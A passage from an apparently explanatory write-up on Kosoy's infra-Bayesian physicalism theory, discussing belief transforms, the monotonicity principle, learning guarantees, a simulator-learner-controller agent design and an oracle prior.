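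The same problem arises with the tiny machine in the ink. If the description includes only the number on the page, the result of the conservative transform is that A isn't running, and the agent has to retract this when it looks at the molecules. So we should read "A isn't running" as "nothing in this belief requires A to run". That is close to what we wanted to know if we have already worked out the world program's full history and logical links, but it can be badly wrong for an agent that is still learning.

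### No uniqueness theorem and no learning guarantees

Neither transform follows from a set of agreed principles. Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one transform could have, which might lead to a better definition or give us more confidence in an existing one. Whoever writes the list would have to choose between the two aims that conflict in the counterexample. Ogren also notes that several of the theory's proofs about quantum mechanics use the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check whether those results still hold without it.

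Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap. Researchers would need to define regret (how much more an agent loses than it would have lost with better knowledge) for these agents and then prove limits on it. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning in the new version. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which restricts the guarantees anyone could prove.

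Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for such agents. (She has also renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism.) In general, an agent can't safely learn about physics by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. It can learn about mathematics by running programs, if it has enough computing power. Her agent therefore has three parts:

- A simulator runs whatever computations it is told to run.
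- A learner chooses these computations, sees their results, and writes a program.
- A controller runs that program and deals with the outside world.

This resembles the child machine of her 2014 proposal, which wrote a program for an adult machine. The definition compares the agent's loss with that of the best policy for the true hypothesis about mathematics. The average difference must shrink towards zero as the learner gets more computing time. The learner may choose its experiments at random, since otherwise a hypothesis could allow the results to change at exactly the points the learner checks. The sketch sets a standard for learning but includes no proof that any agent meets it.

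For this agent, Kosoy suggests a version of the oracle prior in which each hypothesis is a machine with two oracles. One oracle answers queries about the results in γ, and the other answers queries about the results in another computational universe γ′. The machine must decide whether γ′ belongs to α, and it may answer no only if the oracles gave different answers to at least one question it asked. A machine for World 1 would query both oracles for A's result and answer no if they disagree, so A runs. A machine for World 3 would never query A's result, so that result stays open.

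Giving up monotonicity creates a new problem for learning. Under monotonicity, running an extra computation could never increase the loss, so the agent had no reason to avoid its own experiments. An agent that can object to a computation may refuse to run a simulation that would teach it something, because the simulation might contain a suffering person. Ogren suggests that the agent may have to ignore such harm on a single trusted computer. Kosoy's sketch similarly ignores the side effects of whatever the simulator runs, including any harm in the computations.
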